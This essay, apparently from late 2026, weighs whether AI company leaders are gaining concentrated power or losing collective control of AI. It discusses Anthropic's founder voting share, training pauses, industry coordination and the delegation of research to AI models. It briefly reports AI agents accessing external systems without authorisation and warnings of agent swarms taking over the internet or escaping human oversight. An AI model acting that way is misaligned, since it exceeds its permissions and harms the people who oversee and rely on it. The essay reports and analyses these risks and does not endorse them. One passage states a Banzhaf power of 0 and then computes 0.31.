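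Four company boards can direct more money than most governments spend in a year, even when investors object. This gives them the power to build data centres, but it is weaker evidence that they can decide how AI affects society. Each board may be spending mainly because the other three are.

### Seven founders and their votes

Anthropic's voting rules are better evidence than its revenue, because they concern decisions. Daily Sabah explains that its seven co-founders will vote among themselves on how to use a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on key corporate matters. If a simple majority of votes decides such a matter, the other shareholders cannot change the result even if they all agree. On the absolute Banzhaf index, each of them has a power of 0. A founder is decisive when the other six split three against three, which happens in

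$$\frac{\binom{6}{3}}{2^6}=\frac{20}{64}\approx 0.31$$

of the possible cases.

The founders do not control everything, since an independent trust elects a majority of the board. Still, the company openly defends the arrangement, arguing that AI will be less dangerous if a smaller number of people hold the capital and make the decisions. Investors did not seem to mind, since they paid $81.3 billion for shares when Anthropic listed on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

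A small group clearly has power over this very large company. The voting rule cannot show how much power the company has over its AI systems, its rivals or anyone else.

### Stopping one company

The most direct evidence that people still make the decisions is that they have stopped some AI work. In September 2026, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", as it wrote in *People must remain in control of the future*. It also cancelled the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model, which Business Today says had failed to meet the company's safety standards.

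Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the long and expensive first stage of training, by at least six weeks. The sceptical blog post Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the new one. Its author does believe that something moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. But the company launched new products on 22 September and 9 November, and its shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines. (An index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.)

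An earlier delay may have been a bigger setback. Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic held back a model called Mythos from February to June, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought the delay had probably used up much of a several-month lead.

OpenAI's claim that the pause hurt its competitive position is plausible but hard to check. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that revenue did not grow for two months and that quarterly revenue was nearly 20% below the company's own projections. The pause might have contributed, but so might the price cuts that Bloomberg describes.

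These cases show that leaders can still stop their own company's training or hold back a product. They have less control over what running systems do, since in 2026 several developers' AI agents accessed external computer systems without authorisation.

### Stopping all of them

The same leaders say they cannot slow the whole industry alone. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but in February 2026 it rewrote its safety policy and dropped that pledge for cases where it has no significant lead. Whether it pauses now depends partly on how fast its rivals move. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter asking for coordination.

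Amodei asked for it too, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026). He proposed that independent evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. He wrote that some coordination would need government support because it was legally difficult. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

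AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September. *AI leaders beg* (2026), an Axios column reprinted by Ya Libnan, reports that eleven weeks later there were no new laws and no real enforcement. In November the companies asked for limits again. OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards.

Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, say that so little happened because competition, the desire for profit and opposition from President Trump stood in the way of a joint effort, although the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time.

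The law is another possible obstacle. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a suit that treats the slowdown itself as an illegal agreement between competitors. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, however, quotes several current and former American officials who think existing law already leaves room for companies to cooperate on safety. But the 2014 guidance that one of them mentioned is about sharing information on cyberattacks, and it may not cover agreements on how fast to develop a model or when to release it.

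It is also unclear how much the leaders want to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". On this view, he lacks the power to bring about a pause and would not use that power if he had it. He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be safe. So continued training does not show that he is unable to stop it. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

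David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, thinks Amodei's plan would amount to "regulatory capture", because large companies can afford to comply with the proposed rules and small ones cannot. If he is right, leaders who ask for limits are trying to gain power. But a rule can protect large companies from competition and also make them safer, so Anthropic's warnings could be sincere even if the company would benefit from the rules.

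### One record, two readings

Mills would probably have seen an elite in this record. A few chief executives, boards and politicians hold the posts from which someone could slow AI down. We know their names, and their decisions matter. They have also described the possible consequences in public, so they could hardly claim later that nobody had foreseen them. Amodei warned in September that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents with the wrong aims might be able to take over the entire internet. OpenAI wrote that even a perfectly aligned system may be beyond human control if it far exceeds human understanding.

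On this reading, the failure to coordinate is also somebody's decision. If the companies asked for a law and the president refused, the decision was the president's rather than an AI company's. Amodei wrote that the risks depend heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. Mills could have quoted this against anyone who said that progress in AI was unstoppable.

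One can also read the record as drift, in which many separate decisions add up to a result that nobody chose. Anthropic has committed more than $500 billion to computing over about a decade, or more than $50 billion a year on average. Daily Sabah reports that it must pay for many parts of this whether or not it uses them. Revenue of $17 billion a quarter comes to $68 billion a year, so if revenue fell by about 25%, an average year's computing bill would take nearly all of it. The company chose these contracts, but they now make it harder to slow down. Two of its largest suppliers, Amazon and Google, are also among its largest shareholders.

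Each customer also decides how much of its own work to hand over to AI, and no customer controls the total. According to Kahawatungu, the number of customers that spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over twelve months grew from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that they included more than half of the Fortune 500.

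Ya Libnan reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Training has continued, but with delays.

The evidence for an elite is fairly strong within each company, where people seem to obey an order to stop a training run. The evidence for drift is stronger across the industry, where each company's pace depends on the others, as with the two insurers that stopped checking their AI. But much of the evidence for drift comes from leaders describing their own constraints, which they have a reason to exaggerate because people blame them less if they had no choice. We should therefore give more weight to signed contracts and cancelled launches than to leaders' essays.

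On balance, a small group of people seems to have gained power in 2025 and 2026. They control more money and computing capacity than before, and their decisions affect more people. It is much less clear that they can jointly decide where AI is going, though there is little evidence so far that they have lost control of their own companies.

### What people have handed over

An elite could still lose control through delegation, and AI companies delegate more than most. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that AI models were writing most of the code at major AI companies. Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development as of August 2026, according to the company's own index. People supervise that work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the figure may be too high or too low.

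A manager can let deputies lead a quarter of her projects without losing a quarter of her power. She may even gain power, because she can now run more projects. Her power depends on whether she can tell when a deputy is getting something wrong and whether she can take a project back. Anthropic is not sure that its customers will always be able to do this with AI agents. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen 2026) reports the company's warning that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with the agents. Anthropic also warned that its growing use of AI in its own research may make its models improve faster than its safety work can. Companies list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so these warnings should not be read as forecasts.

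For most people, the more pressing question is whether employers still need them. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers, but they did not find widespread displacement. It is hard to know how much of the gap AI caused, because technology firms, which employ many people in exposed jobs, also cut hiring after interest rates rose in 2022.

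If AI is the cause, it is preventing these young people from gaining leverage. Finance.ua also reports that Microsoft offered voluntary departure programmes to about 60,000 employees while spending $45.2 billion on capital investment in one quarter. Microsoft seems to be shifting money from staff to machines. This does not show that all humans are losing power, because Microsoft's directors made both decisions and may benefit from them.

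AI researchers seem to have more leverage than most employees, because their skills are scarce and their employers depend on them. The leaders' agreement in September came after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and publicly warned of the danger to humanity. Amodei gave other reasons for changing his mind, so the resignation may not have caused the agreement. But if staff at one of these companies refused to train a model, they could probably delay it. That would be evidence that another human group has power, at least until AI systems could do the training without them.

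### Observations that would separate concentration from collective loss

Rising revenue fits both futures, and so does more delegation. Some other observations would fit one much better than the other.

| What happens | Sign of concentration | Sign of collective loss |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders agree to slow down, and the law lets them | Every company slows down | The companies carry on although their leaders want to stop |
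| Anthropic stops using Claude in its research for a month | Its researchers continue, more slowly | Nobody can continue the work or check what Claude did |
| An auditor finds a dangerous fault in a profitable model | The board withdraws the model | The board orders a withdrawal but cannot carry it out |
| One company gets far ahead of the others | Its leaders can choose a slower pace | They still cannot slow down |

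The first of these comes closest to what leaders have already tried. For a fair test, the leaders would have to set a date in advance, accept a real loss and let outsiders check. If the government forbade the agreement, the test would show that the government, which is also made up of people, had power. If the companies never seriously tried, the test would show very little about what they could do. Autumn 2026 was not a fair test, because the leaders had no binding agreement and Amodei did not want a full pause.

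One way to judge these leaders' sincerity is by how they respond to a bill that would cost them money. Leaders who wanted to look responsible might praise regulation in general but lobby against the bill, while those who wanted a slowdown but could not bring one about alone would support it, and might lose.

Outsiders also need to be able to see what happens. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, credits the companies with letting evaluators in, but says they don't give evaluators the full access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property. Under the White House accord, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Meeting these dates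 would show only that a company had hired an auditor and held a review, so a board's response to a bad report would be more informative.

Anthropic has begun a small version of the second test. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Tech Trenches points out that the company decides which work counts as exempt safety research. Researchers can also still use older models, so the rule does not show whether they could manage without AI. A month without any AI would show much more but would probably be expensive.

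The last test may never be possible, but OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has discussed the situation it would require. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that he told staff about a possible future in which a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips AI systems run on. If that firm's leaders wanted to slow down but could not, competition would not be the reason.
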